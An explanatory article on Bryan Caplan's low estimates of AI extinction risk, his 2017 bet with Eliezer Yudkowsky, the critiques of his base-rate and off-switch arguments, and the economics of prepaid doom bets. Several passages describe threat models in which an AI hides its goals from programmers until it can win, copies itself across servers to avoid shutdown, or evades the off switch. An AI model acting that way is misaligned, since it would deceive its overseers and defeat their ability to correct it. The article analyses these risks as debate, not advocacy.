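# Bryan Caplan's low estimates of AI existential risk

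## Who is Bryan Caplan, and how low is his estimate?

Bryan Caplan is an economist at George Mason University who thinks artificial intelligence (AI) is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. He has played down the danger in print since at least 2008, and since January 2017 he has had a cash bet on the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the opposite. They disagree about existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

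Most of Caplan's work is not about AI. His books include *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, *The Case Against Education* and *Open Borders*, and he is openly libertarian. From 2005 to 2022 he wrote for EconLog, a blog on the economics website Econlib, and then moved to his own blog, Bet On It. In its first post, *What's In the Name?*, he explained the title by arguing that public bets make people turn vague talk into precise statements and show how much they really disagree about them. He added that, over the years, others can use a bettor's record to judge how far to trust him.

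Caplan also treats bets as a test of sincerity. In a late-2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, he said that when he asks people with extravagant political opinions to name their odds, their confidence "suddenly plummets". His example was someone who says that nobody will ever want to come back to Texas unless the state changes its abortion law. Caplan would offer that person 100 to 1 that migration into Texas next year is greater than zero.

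Caplan has turned betting into a personal code, the Bettor's Oath. Its central line, as reproduced by the forecasting site Metaculus, is "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." The economist Tyler Cowen suspected that bettors simply enjoy other people's comeuppance. Caplan replied in a 2013 Econlib post by quoting another line of the oath, which promises not to shame an opponent who loses. He keeps a public inventory of his bets. He does not think any single bet proves much, and in *What a Bet Shows* he gave more weight to long records.

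Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley when it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which introduces him as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI" and self-improving AI. Caplan called him "the foremost and probably most extreme AI pessimist" in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023).

### The terms of the disagreement

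Both men are talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at human level or above. The fear is of nonaligned AI, which has goals that its makers or humanity would not want. Yudkowsky's older term for nonaligned AI, used throughout the early posts, is "Unfriendly AI".

In March 2016 Yudkowsky reduced his case to four statements and asked which ones Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) answered them one by one, and the exchange is still the best short summary of their disagreement.

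The first statement was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, good or bad. On this view, a machine could be brilliant at physics and strategy but have no goal except making more paperclips. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the wording too jargon-heavy to judge.

The next claim was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an AI the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. Caplan replied only "Agree." The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It needs matter, so it could use human bodies without hating people. It also has a reason to improve itself, because it would make more paperclips if it were cleverer, and a reason to seem friendly until it is almost sure of winning, because its programmers might stop it if they understood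 its goal.

They disagreed about the third statement. Rapid takeoff, also called "foom", is a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in a short time. Its proponents usually have in mind a loop in which an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself, and the improved version does the next round better. Yudkowsky had debated this at length with Robin Hanson, Caplan's colleague at George Mason, and Caplan thought Hanson had won. In a comment under Caplan's reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AGI could pass a one-hour conversational test of every human capability that such a test can reach.

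Caplan rejected the last statement, the conclusion that nonaligned AI is a critical problem. He did accept a weaker premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice", because he expected many governments to build such AIs on purpose. He accepts that AI can be dangerous in the hands of dangerous people, and scorns only the idea that it will turn on humanity by itself.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, used as the starting point for a forecast. In a post on Econlib (2016), a few days before the exchange, Caplan told readers to start with the base rate when judging any prediction of disaster. The resulting forecast depends a good deal on which kind of event the forecaster counts.

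### What he has said since 2008

Caplan's earliest statement on AI risk is mild. In August 2008 he reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book to which he had contributed a chapter, for Econlib (2008). Nuclear war was the only risk in the book that concerned him. He wrote that it was "not clear" that any of the others, including AI, was a greater threat to his readers' lives than airplane travel.

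By March 2016 Caplan was firmer. His post that began the exchange with Yudkowsky listed AI, "the Terminator scenario", with mass famine and all-out nuclear war among the nightmares a morbid person could imagine progress leading to. In his point-by-point reply, he saw "no reason" to think Yudkowsky's rapid-takeoff scenarios were plausible. When he announced the bet in January 2017, he called the worry about AI ending the world "fanciful".

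Caplan used his harshest wording soon afterwards, in Sean Illing's *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence?*, a Vox survey of 17 experts. He wrote, "Terminator scenarios where AI turns on mankind are just paranoid." A New York University page dates the survey to 22 February 2018, but it must be older, because the economist Scott Sumner quoted Caplan's answer in a post on Econlib, where readers were already arguing about it on 14 March 2017.

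In early 2022, on the Utilitarian Podcast, Caplan classed AI risk among the "fanciful scenarios" that keep children on the edge of their seats. He added that the share of such scenarios that come true is "not zero", since people did learn to fly. He also spoke to 80,000 Hours that April, but that interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Bryan Caplan on why lazy parenting is actually OK* (2022), is about parenting, voters and free will. In their next interview, in late 2023, the host, Rob Wiblin, said listeners had been asking for a section on AI since 2018 and were "finally" getting one.

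Between those two interviews OpenAI released GPT-4, and Caplan told The Guardian in April 2023 that it had improved far faster than he had expected. In the same conversation, he called the idea of an AI that raises its own intelligence without limit a "bizarre argument". He said its defenders do not come off as crazy, "but I just think that they are". Late that year he told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his mind a lot about what AI can do, but not about the danger. He said "my negative tail risk is very low", meaning the chance he gives to the very bad outcomes. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), which announced a second bet of the same type, he granted that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but wrote that he still "scoff[s]" at AI-driven human extinction.

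Caplan's language has changed little over ten years of rapid progress in AI. It seems to depend more on the format. He uses "paranoid" and "Bah!" in blog posts and one-paragraph answers, but is more guarded in long interviews. He told Wiblin that the argument that had made him think most was Hanson's, who asked whether people would go a million years without letting machines replace them. Caplan conceded that "lord only knows" over that span, and his confidence is limited to the coming decades.

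### Has he ever given a number?

In 2016 Caplan complained that Yudkowsky had not given "an unconditional probability with a time frame", and cited Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, but said that nobody has good knowledge of when AGI will arrive. When pressed to infer a forecast from his own behaviour, he said he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years.

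Caplan has not met the same demand. None of the statements above contains a probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and no such figure from him has been found elsewhere.

He is willing to put numbers on other murky questions. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he gave a 5% chance, admittedly a guess, that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. On the Utilitarian Podcast, he gave an 80% chance that Kim Jong-un will rule North Korea until his death. He also rejected the excuse that an unprecedented event has no probability, because anyone who says that cannot call the probability small either. By his own standards, then, he should give a figure for AI, and it is fair to criticize him for not doing so.

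Caplan has left a handful of remarks that put an upper limit on his estimate. The tightest limit comes from the post announcing the bet. He reckoned that he would regret the deal if real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) averaged more than 5.5% a year until 2030, since his money would then have grown as much without the bet. He thought rates that high were "highly unlikely", but "still vastly more likely than Eliezer's doomsday scenario".

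Caplan therefore considers doom far less likely than high interest rates, which he already thinks are improbable. The number depends on what his words mean. If "highly unlikely" means 10% and "vastly" means ten times, his probability of doom is at most 1%. If they mean 1% and a thousand times, it is at most 0.001%. Both readings are ordinary, but they differ by a factor of a thousand. His remark also covers only what he was betting on, the end of the world through nonaligned AI before 1 January 2030. It sets no upper limit on the risk by 2050 or 2100, and it doesn't cover people using an obedient AI to kill on a huge scale.

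The interviews add two looser limits on his estimate. In 2022 he said that a prediction market (a market where traders bet on future events) showing a 10% chance of "very serious AI risk" would change his mind a lot, which implies that his own figure was well below that. In 2023 Wiblin asked whether, by 2060, there would be AI agents that pursue their own goals as independently as people do. After confirming that this meant goals the designers could no longer edit, Caplan answered "under 1%".

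That last figure is the probability of a precondition for extinction, not of extinction itself. Caplan says he would not worry about even ten billion machine workers as long as people had programmed them to do what people want, so in his view an AI takeover more or less requires uneditable machines. His probability of a takeover by 2060 should therefore also be under 1%, and probably well under, because he said the existence of such machines would make him only "at least moderately more worried". His worry would multiply "quite a bit" if they had also found a way around the off switch.

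In the 2008 review, Caplan used a figure of one in a million to show why small risks can deserve study, but he did not attach it to AI. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, so a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is worth $70,000. He added that nobody sensible loses sleep over a personal risk of that size.

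All this suggests that Caplan puts the chance of extinction through nonaligned AI somewhere below 1% over the next few decades, and perhaps very far below. For comparison, the XPT, a forecasting tournament on existential risks whose report came out in 2023, asked participants for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 3.9% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accurate prediction, according to a passage from the report quoted by a reader of the podcast The Studies Show. Wiblin told Caplan that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI going very badly, which is a wider category than extinction. Shapira, a commentator who campaigns on the danger of AI, puts the chance of doom at 50%.

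Caplan's estimate is far below those of the specialists and the campaigners, but it may not be far below the superforecasters'. An estimate of a few tenths of a percent would be close to theirs, while one of 0.001% would be almost four hundred times lower. The comparison is inexact because their forecasts run to 2100 and his clearest remark stops at 2030. Both groups in the tournament named AI as the most likely cause of extinction among the options they considered, whereas Caplan put nuclear war well ahead of it in both 2008 and 2022.

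## Why does he think AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity, and what do critics reply?

Caplan starts from the record of past predictions of doom, which he thinks is so bad that a new prediction needs unusually strong support. He doesn't think the argument for rapid AI takeoff provides it. When pressed, he argues that people build machines to serve people and can switch them off.

### The record of false alarms

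In the March 2016 Econlib post that provoked his exchange with Yudkowsky, Caplan named five forces that have made life much better "so far": industrialization, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. Anyone with a morbid imagination can picture each one leading to a catastrophe. Caplan offered three steps for guessing how likely these catastrophes are.

The forecaster starts with the base rate. Caplan argued that disasters must be very rare, because otherwise humanity would be extinct or back in the Stone Age, and it is "overwhelmingly unlikely that we've gotten lucky a million times in a row". The forecaster then considers how long things have gone well, giving heavy weight to centuries of success. Finally, the forecaster checks how long people have been predicting doom from the same source. A fear of industry that goes back to 1750 is probably a sign of paranoia,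 while one that began ten years ago deserves more attention. Caplan closed by asking anyone who is "selectively morbid" why one nightmare should be so much more compelling than the rest.

Applied to AI, these steps are less reassuring than he implied. People have lived with computers for decades rather than centuries, and they have never lived with AGI. The history of doom-saying is also shorter than it looks. The blogger newellstreet, in *On AI Doom*, agrees that people should distrust their fears if every earlier generation had equally well-argued ones. But as far as the blogger could tell, scientifically serious worries about human extinction began only with nuclear weapons.

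In a related objection under Caplan's post, a reader called Koenfucius argued that nobody had the technology to wipe out humanity until perhaps ten generations ago, so the first 999,995 of Caplan's million lucky escapes involved no luck. This matters because the estimated risk depends heavily on the number of trials. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for events that have never happened, puts the chance that the next trial fails at 1 in n + 2 after n safe trials. A million safe trials give a risk of about one in a million, but five give one in seven. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for AI, and five trials are too few to justify either reassurance or alarm.

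Koenfucius also pointed out that only survivors can inspect the record. Every forecaster therefore finds a history without human extinction, however dangerous the world is. One partial defence of Caplan is that a very dangerous world should also produce many disasters that kill a large part of humanity but leave witnesses, and those are rare in recorded history. This defence works better for war and disease than for an AI that would hide its intentions until it could win.

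Yudkowsky objected to the method. He distinguished surface generalisations, which are patterns in outcomes, from deep generalisations about the causes that produce them. He argued that if telescopes showed a giant asteroid heading for Earth, centuries of rising living standards would be no comfort, because that trend has no effect on gravity. He added that human brains produced the whole record so far, so it may be a poor guide to AI, just as statistics about one barrel of billiard balls may not apply to another.

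Yudkowsky is right about the asteroid, because a good causal model does override a base rate. But physicists have tested gravity for centuries, and nobody has tested a theory of how superhuman AI behaves. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he wrote that the "metaphorical laws of gravity governing AGIs" shouldn't feel so crisp to most other people. The dispute is over whether he has a good causal model, and Caplan's three steps can't settle that.

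Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have since answered the charge of selective morbidity. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they describe themselves as more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, biotechnology and many other technologies, and as somewhat less worried about nuclear war. Caplan had asked for a reason to treat one nightmare differently. Theirs is that other technologies, unlike smarter-than-human AI, do not think for themselves, plot ways to escape or build even more powerful technology.

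By 2023 Caplan had a shorter version of the argument. He told Wiblin that people who announced the end of humanity had never been right. The standard retort, which the blogger Scott Alexander calls "base rate ping pong," is that someone else can average the deaths from new technologies that people could turn into weapons and get a frightening number. Caplan knew this retort and replied that anyone who treats all base rates as equally good has given up on learning from experience. Wiblin agreed that some are better than others, but suggested taking the average or median of five or ten plausible ones.

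Wiblin's procedure is more sensible than relying on one favourite base rate, and it would probably not give a figure as low as Caplan's. For example, in *AI Bet!*, shortly before GPT-4 upset his expectations, Caplan put the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more. That could still leave as many as one technology in twenty that delivers, so this base rate alone cannot push the risk from AI below 1%. Caplan's base rates justify a low starting estimate, but he needs his other arguments to keep it that low.

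### What he granted Yudkowsky in 2016

Yudkowsky answered the "selectively morbid" challenge with his four claims: orthogonality, instrumental convergence, rapid takeoff, and the conclusion that nonaligned AI is a critical problem. Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice and agreed with instrumental convergence, but he rejected rapid takeoff and the conclusion.

Caplan rejected the conclusion, calling "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry" because no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He did expect governments to build dangerous AIs on purpose, but these scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. A bigger role for AIs even made him "a little less worried", given how often human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics.

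Caplan did not address the reasons Yudkowsky had already given for why AIs might turn out dangerous without anyone wanting it. Yudkowsky compared making AI safe to launching a rocket, where stresses far greater than those on a bridge destroy anything built with ordinary care. He also compared it to sending a probe to Neptune, which engineers cannot repair once a fault has disabled its antenna. He likened it to cryptography as well, because if something goes wrong, a powerful mind may be searching the safety measures for loopholes, so a designer who sees no flaw has learned very little. He added that companies can make money from today's AI without solving any of these problems.

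These reasons are strongest if takeoff is rapid, so most of the disagreement is about how fast takeoff will be. If AI improves slowly, early failures will occur in systems too weak to resist correction, and engineers can fix them as they fix cars and aircraft. Rival AIs of similar ability could also keep one another in check. After a rapid takeoff, the first serious failure might come from a system that nobody can correct. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about everything except speed can therefore reasonably expect trial and error to work.

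Caplan's acceptance of instrumental convergence is still a problem for his argument. A commenter named John immediately noticed that it seems to make dangerous AIs easy to build by accident, without a malevolent government. John was right, because the maker of the paperclip machine wanted paperclips, and the danger came from subgoals that nobody asked for. The statement Caplan agreed to even mentioned AIs that hide their real thoughts from their programmers, and his whole answer was "Agree." He could have replied that nobody will build machines that pursue one goal without limit, but he would then have had to defend that claim.

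In the comments, Yudkowsky offered him three possible reasons for not worrying:

- A paperclip maximiser would not be dangerous even if it were smarter than people.
- A maximiser of roughly human intelligence would not be dangerous, and AIs will not become much smarter than that.
- AIs as un-nice as a paperclip maximiser are improbable unless governments create them deliberately.

Caplan did not reply in the thread. His post had already pointed to the last reason, which also best fits his later interviews, though he partly falls back on the second. In 2023 Wiblin described Caplan's position as having two levels, since he doubts both that machines could take over and that they would ever have hostile goals. Caplan agreed, and added the kill switch as a further protection.

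Caplan can't simply multiply the chances of an AI getting past each barrier, because the barriers are not independent. If they were, an AI with a 10% chance of getting past each of two barriers would have only a 1% chance of getting past both. But an AI clever enough to take over would also be better at concealing its goals and avoiding being switched off.

### Does takeoff need infinite intelligence?

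Caplan has mostly deferred to Hanson on takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) wrote that, in the scenario at issue, the loop of self-improvement could produce an AI able to take over the world "within perhaps weeks or even hours".

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that most innovation has come in small steps, even in fast periods such as the industrial revolution. He therefore expects many organisations to supply many competing AIs, with no single system far ahead. Most mistakes would hurt those organisations and their customers, which gives them good reason to test for bad behaviour. He thinks the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners.

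This supports Caplan on speed, but less on who ends up in charge. Hanson accepts that a coalition of AIs might seize most property and that most humans might then die, though he thinks the fear of punishment and of further revolutions would usually prevent it. He also thinks AIs might peacefully grow so rich that humans no longer run civilisation, so his view doesn't support Caplan's expectation that machines will remain tools.

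Unlike Hanson, Caplan also doubts that superintelligence is plausible. In a 2013 Econlib post, he argued that clever people, including those who spend their lives studying intelligence, do not seem to become any cleverer. He also argued that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so each improvement should be smaller than the one before. Ten years later he repeated the second point to The Guardian, saying that "nothing else has ever been infinite."

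One reader of the 2013 post, jsalvatier, answered both points, arguing that people cannot rewrite their own brains but an AI with access to its source code could rewrite itself. Even if that process must stop somewhere, jsalvatier added, it may stop far above the human level, for instance at a mind that runs a hundred times faster. Another reader, Eelco Hoogendoorn, sided with Caplan, arguing that the brain is so energy-efficient that machines trying to surpass it will soon hit physical limits.

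An AI's self-improvement could level off and still leave it far more capable than people. Suppose an AI starts at human level, scored as 1, and its first round of self-improvement adds 1. If every later round adds half as much as the round before, the total approaches 3 and never passes it. If every round adds 90% as much, the limit is 11, and more than half of the gain arrives in the first seven rounds. At 99%, the limit is 101. All three processes obey Caplan's rule. Real intelligence does not fit on a single scale like this, but the argument for doom still requires only a finite advantage, large enough for the AI to defeat people and escape correction.

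Caplan also argues that intelligence may not give an AI that much power, which is a better objection than his one about infinity. He told Wiblin that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He also cited the economist Charles Jones for evidence that good ideas are getting harder to find, so that the same progress now takes perhaps ten times as many minds. Both points are reasons to doubt that an AI could take over through intelligence alone.

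They count less against an argument from Holden Karnofsky that doesn't require superintelligence, which Wiblin put to Caplan. People can copy software, so the number of machine workers can grow much faster than the number of humans. Wiblin put the current growth rates at roughly 100% a year for "thinking machines" and 1% for people. If one million human-level machine workers doubled every year, there would be eight billion in 13 years. Caplan was unmoved, because machines already outnumber him and serve him. His answer to Karnofsky therefore depends on people controlling the machines, not on the speed of takeoff.

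In 2013 Caplan summed up his view of superintelligence as "I'll believe it when I see it". Since then, part of the loop in which AI helps improve AI has become visible. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran an internal test comparing Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

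Other measures have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete alone, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests can measure. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark reluctantly concluded that a takeoff towards fully automated AI research is happening.

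Caplan's first reason from 2013 no longer holds, because AI systems now help to build their successors, whatever is true of clever people. His second reason may still hold, because automating research does not guarantee that each round will yield as much improvement as the last.

A high chance of rapid takeoff would not by itself imply a high chance of extinction, but it would limit what Caplan could consistently say. Someone who gave rapid takeoff a 20% chance before 2030, but put the risk of extinction by then below 1%, would have to believe that such a takeoff had less than a 5% chance of killing everyone by that date. That belief is defensible, but it needs an argument about how AIs will behave.

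### Dogs, bugs and malicious users

In his answer to Illing's Vox survey, Caplan wrote that AI is no scarier than the people behind it because, like domesticated animals, it exists to serve its creators. In North Korean hands, he wrote, it would be scary in the way that long-range missiles are. He developed the animal comparison with Wiblin, saying that when people first tamed wolves, a worrier could have asked what they might become after 10,000 years of improvement. But people controlled the changes throughout, and "we have not bred the dog that turns on its master".

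The analogy has some merit, because breeders got tame animals without understanding genes, by keeping the ones that behaved well, and AI developers also shape behaviour without fully understanding what goes on inside their systems. But dogs stayed less intelligent than their breeders, and the dispute is about machines that become at least as intelligent as their developers. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* reverses the comparison, with humans becoming dependent and tame. Caplan would still win his bet in that world, but it might count as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost control of its future.

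Scott Sumner's March 2017 reply on Econlib focused on people misusing AI rather than on AI rebelling. Sumner granted that AI may be no worse than the humans behind it, but pointed out that some humans are very bad. Threats of retaliation can restrain even North Korea's leaders, he argued, but would not restrain a future Unabomber willing to die to save the animal kingdom from mankind. He asked whether Caplan expected that only governments would have AI, or that AI would never be powerful enough to serve as a weapon of mass destruction.

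Caplan gave a partial answer in 2023, when Wiblin asked about engineered viruses. Wiblin feared that a job requiring 1,000 biologists would come to require 100, and then fewer than ten. Caplan thought AI might double the risk, but from a low starting point, because attackers also need laboratories and materials, not just good advice. This point is reasonable for the next few years, but weaker if the number of people required keeps falling. Sumner's objection refutes the reassuring part of the Vox answer. It does not address the claim that AI will not turn on people by itself, which Sumner told his commenters was not the subject of his post.

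Sumner also thought the division among experts was itself alarming when the issue was a threat to humanity. He compared it to the minimum wage, over which economists split because nobody knows enough to settle the matter. Several commenters objected that the worried people he named, such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, were not AI researchers. That objection is weaker now, since the AI specialists in the XPT tournament thought extinction through AI much more likely than the superforecasters did. Disagreement is a good reason for an outsider not to be sure that the risk is tiny, though it does not show that the risk is high.

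A more direct objection to the analogy is that a machine designed to serve people may not do so, because software has bugs. Commenting on Caplan's 2016 reply, a programmer called roystgnr wrote that Caplan seemed to ignore the possibility that an AI could have a bug, like "every large computer program ever written". The programmer had repaired bugs that corrupted files and whole hard drives, and always began by turning something off and restoring a backup, but there is no backup of the world.

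Caplan argues that people could shut off a dangerous AI, and he asked Wiblin when they had ever built a machine they could not shut off. Wiblin called this a weak argument, because an AI could copy itself onto servers around the world, either by its own choice or on someone's orders. Caplan replied that defenders would have AI too, and that no single mistake has ever brought down a whole society. He may be right about the defenders, but his reply relies on the outcome of an arms race, about which he admitted having no strong intuition.

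Hanson relies on companies to catch dangerous faults by monitoring and testing their systems. That works only while developers can still recognise bad behaviour. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports Anthropic's worry that if AI fully automates its own improvement, rare failures could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

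## What did he bet against Yudkowsky, and what do the odds reveal?

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. If nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation since 2017. They made the bet ten months after their 2016 exchange, and Caplan published the full terms, which Yudkowsky had written.

Most of the bet's terms define the end of the world. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" at the deadline, so he would win even if AI had killed billions of people or had taken over and kept a few alive. Yudkowsky wins most clearly if no such humans remain and an AGI outside human control is wasting most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment", the matter and energy that a future civilisation could have used.

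Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AGI that obeys them, but not if somebody builds an AGI and releases it. He wrote that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect his winnings if it did.

Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he proposed the bet after losing two others in 2016, each for several thousand dollars. He had bet against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets, so Yudkowsky half-jokingly planned to exploit both streaks by betting him that AI would destroy the world. He warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief, and admitted that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably hope to get from Caplan's winning streak.

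### Paying the pessimist first

A pessimist has no reason to make an ordinary bet on human extinction, because they couldn't collect if they won. In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays first, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

Garett Jones, another George Mason economist, had already described this kind of bet on Econlib (2012) as an "uninsurance policy". Unlike an ordinary insurer, the seller pays out only if disaster doesn't happen. For a policy lasting a dozen years, Jones suggested that the pessimist promise about $2 for each dollar received today if collateral backs the promise, and perhaps $4 if nothing does. Those prices amount to returns of about 6% and 12% a year, and the higher one compensates the optimist for the risk of not being paid. Caplan accepted roughly the lower price, adjusted for inflation, although his published terms mention no collateral.

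Yudkowsky had suggested a similar scheme in 2007. In *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*, Maxwell gives the example of two people who expect the apocalypse in 2020 and 2030. The one who expects it later pays the other a fixed sum every year until 2020, then receives twice as much every year until 2030. Hanson raised the main criticism of such prepaid bets, which is that they would mostly reproduce ordinary interest rates, since those already combine people's impatience with their doubts about ever having to pay. Yudkowsky came to agree years before he bet against Caplan. In *Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of Jones's post, he called Hanson's objection "a bit knockdown" and wrote that he should have just said "Oops".

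### What the odds imply

Caplan needs a real return of about 5.5% a year to double his money in 13 years. Whether the bet is good for him depends on what he would otherwise have done with the $100.

Suppose he would have spent it. He then gives up $100 of spending now for $200 of spending in 2030, which he gets only if the world survives. Let p be the probability of doom, and let r be the yearly rate at which he discounts later spending. The bet breaks even when

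(1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13 = 100, which gives p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

This p is the break-even probability, at which a bettor neither gains nor loses on average. It is 50% if r is zero, about 35% if r is 2%, 17% if r is 4%, and zero if r is 5.5%. Caplan gains on average if his probability of doom is below p, and Yudkowsky gains if his is above it, provided Yudkowsky spends the $100 now and discounts at the same rate.

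Caplan analysed the bet as an investor who would otherwise have saved the money. If AI ends the world, he would have lost his savings anyway, so betting loses him nothing extra. If the world survives, he gets $200 from the bet, or $100 × (1 + r)^13 from his savings, where r is now their real return. The bet is better whenever that return is below 5.5%, whatever p is. Even an investor who thought doom 90% likely should prefer the bet to a savings account that pays 2%, although someone that pessimistic would have little reason to save at all.

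The odds therefore reveal very little about Caplan's probability of doom, since they are consistent with both one in a million and 10%. His remark that high interest rates were far more likely than doom is much better evidence than his willingness to bet.

Yudkowsky received $100 and would return $200 if he lost, for a net loss of $100. Those are even odds, which imply a 50% probability of doom by 2030 before any allowance for interest and less after it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, thought he was risking $200 to win $100, and inferred that he put the probability above two-thirds. When Yudkowsky corrected her, she agreed that the bet's unusual format had misled her. He complained that people's mistakes about him tend to make his views look more extreme than they are.

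### Is it just a loan?

Commenting on Caplan's announcement, Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. He answered that the bet put two prominent intellectuals' predictions on record, and he thought it was otherwise "really just a loan".

Sumner is right about the finances. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5%, the bank loan would be the better deal whatever he thought about doom, because he would repay neither lender if the world ended. One commenter in a later discussion argued that the two deals were nearly identical, but didn't account for inflation. At 6% interest, a $100 bank loan grows to $213.29 in 13 years, close to the $200 that Yudkowsky would owe Caplan. But the $213.29 is in 2030 dollars, whereas the $200 rises with inflation. If inflation averaged 2%, Yudkowsky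 would owe Caplan about $259, or about $45 more than he would owe the bank. At 3% inflation, the difference would be about $80.

Caplan has made an unsecured loan to Yudkowsky. A reader named Ted Sanders thought the most important question was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Even a small risk of nonpayment matters. Global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022, and at that rate $100 grows to $189 in 13 years, so a 6% chance that Yudkowsky doesn't pay would cancel the bet's advantage over stocks. If Caplan's alternative were safe bonds paying 1.6%, he could accept a 38% chance of not being paid. Another reader, Sam, suggested that Yudkowsky might be less creditworthy the more strongly he believes in doom, because a person who expects the world to end has less reason to keep money for repaying debts.

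The effect on reputation is even more lopsided. Caplan can add a famous win to his record if people are alive in 2030. Yudkowsky can't improve his reputation by winning, because he wins only if AI kills everyone, so all he can gain is the use of $100 in the meantime.

A prepaid bet can still reveal something about the pessimist if the repayment is much larger than a normal loan would require. In the same comment thread, a reader called entirelyuseless reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 plus inflation if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. If Yudkowsky took that bet for the money, he must have thought the probability of such an outcome was only around 1%, before interest. A larger repayment does not clarify the optimist's beliefs, since an optimist who saves will always accept a better return.

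### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

In his 2026 post, Caplan wrote that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He added that people who took their own pessimism seriously "obviously would so borrow".

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had worked out a more careful version of this argument in January 2023, in *AGI and the EMH*. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect all public information. They imagine someone who expects a 50% chance of human extinction next year and can borrow at a real rate of zero. That person can borrow $10 and expect to repay $5 on average. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

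The argument is sound, but it applies to fewer people than Caplan suggests. Suppose someone considering a four-year loan values a dollar spent now and a dollar spent later equally. With a 50% chance of doom before the loan falls due, borrowing pays at any real rate below 19%. With a 10% chance, it pays only below 2.7%, and few people can get an unsecured loan that cheap. Most people who worry about AI give lower probabilities or expect the danger later. By their own estimates, they will probably survive and have to repay the debt, and being short of money then could hurt them more than extra spending now would help.

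Chow and his co-authors had also recommended betting that real interest rates would rise, for instance by selling government bonds short (borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of their post. He granted that somebody who knew for certain that the world would end in 2030 should not bother saving for retirement. But a bet on interest rates pays off only if other investors come to share that belief while there is still time to collect, and he doubted that they would, even a week before the end. Traders who bet on doom would therefore die before being paid if they were right, and they might be fired if they were wrong.

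This is a good answer to the advice about bonds but not to the argument for borrowing, because a borrower gets the money immediately and doesn't need anyone else to agree. Chow and his co-authors had made that distinction themselves. Other participants replied that nobody offers unsecured personal loans with most of the repayment 15 or more years away. Yudkowsky's own conditions for borrowing were blatantly shorter timelines, the availability of long-term loans, and something useful to do with the money.

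Homeowners have an easier way to borrow. A reader of Jones's 2012 post, gwern, noted that people can mortgage a house, spend the money and go on living there. Another reader found it odd that survivalists are not heavily in debt, and wondered whether they were hedging their bets. So Caplan can fairly ask homeowners who say that doom is more likely than not within a few years why they don't borrow more. Those who want to prevent the catastrophe may need time or political support more than cash, and a last spending spree may not appeal to them. An Econlib blogger who admired Caplan's betting record made a similar point about ordinary bets, writing that small wins would not change the blogger's life and that losing would feel bad.

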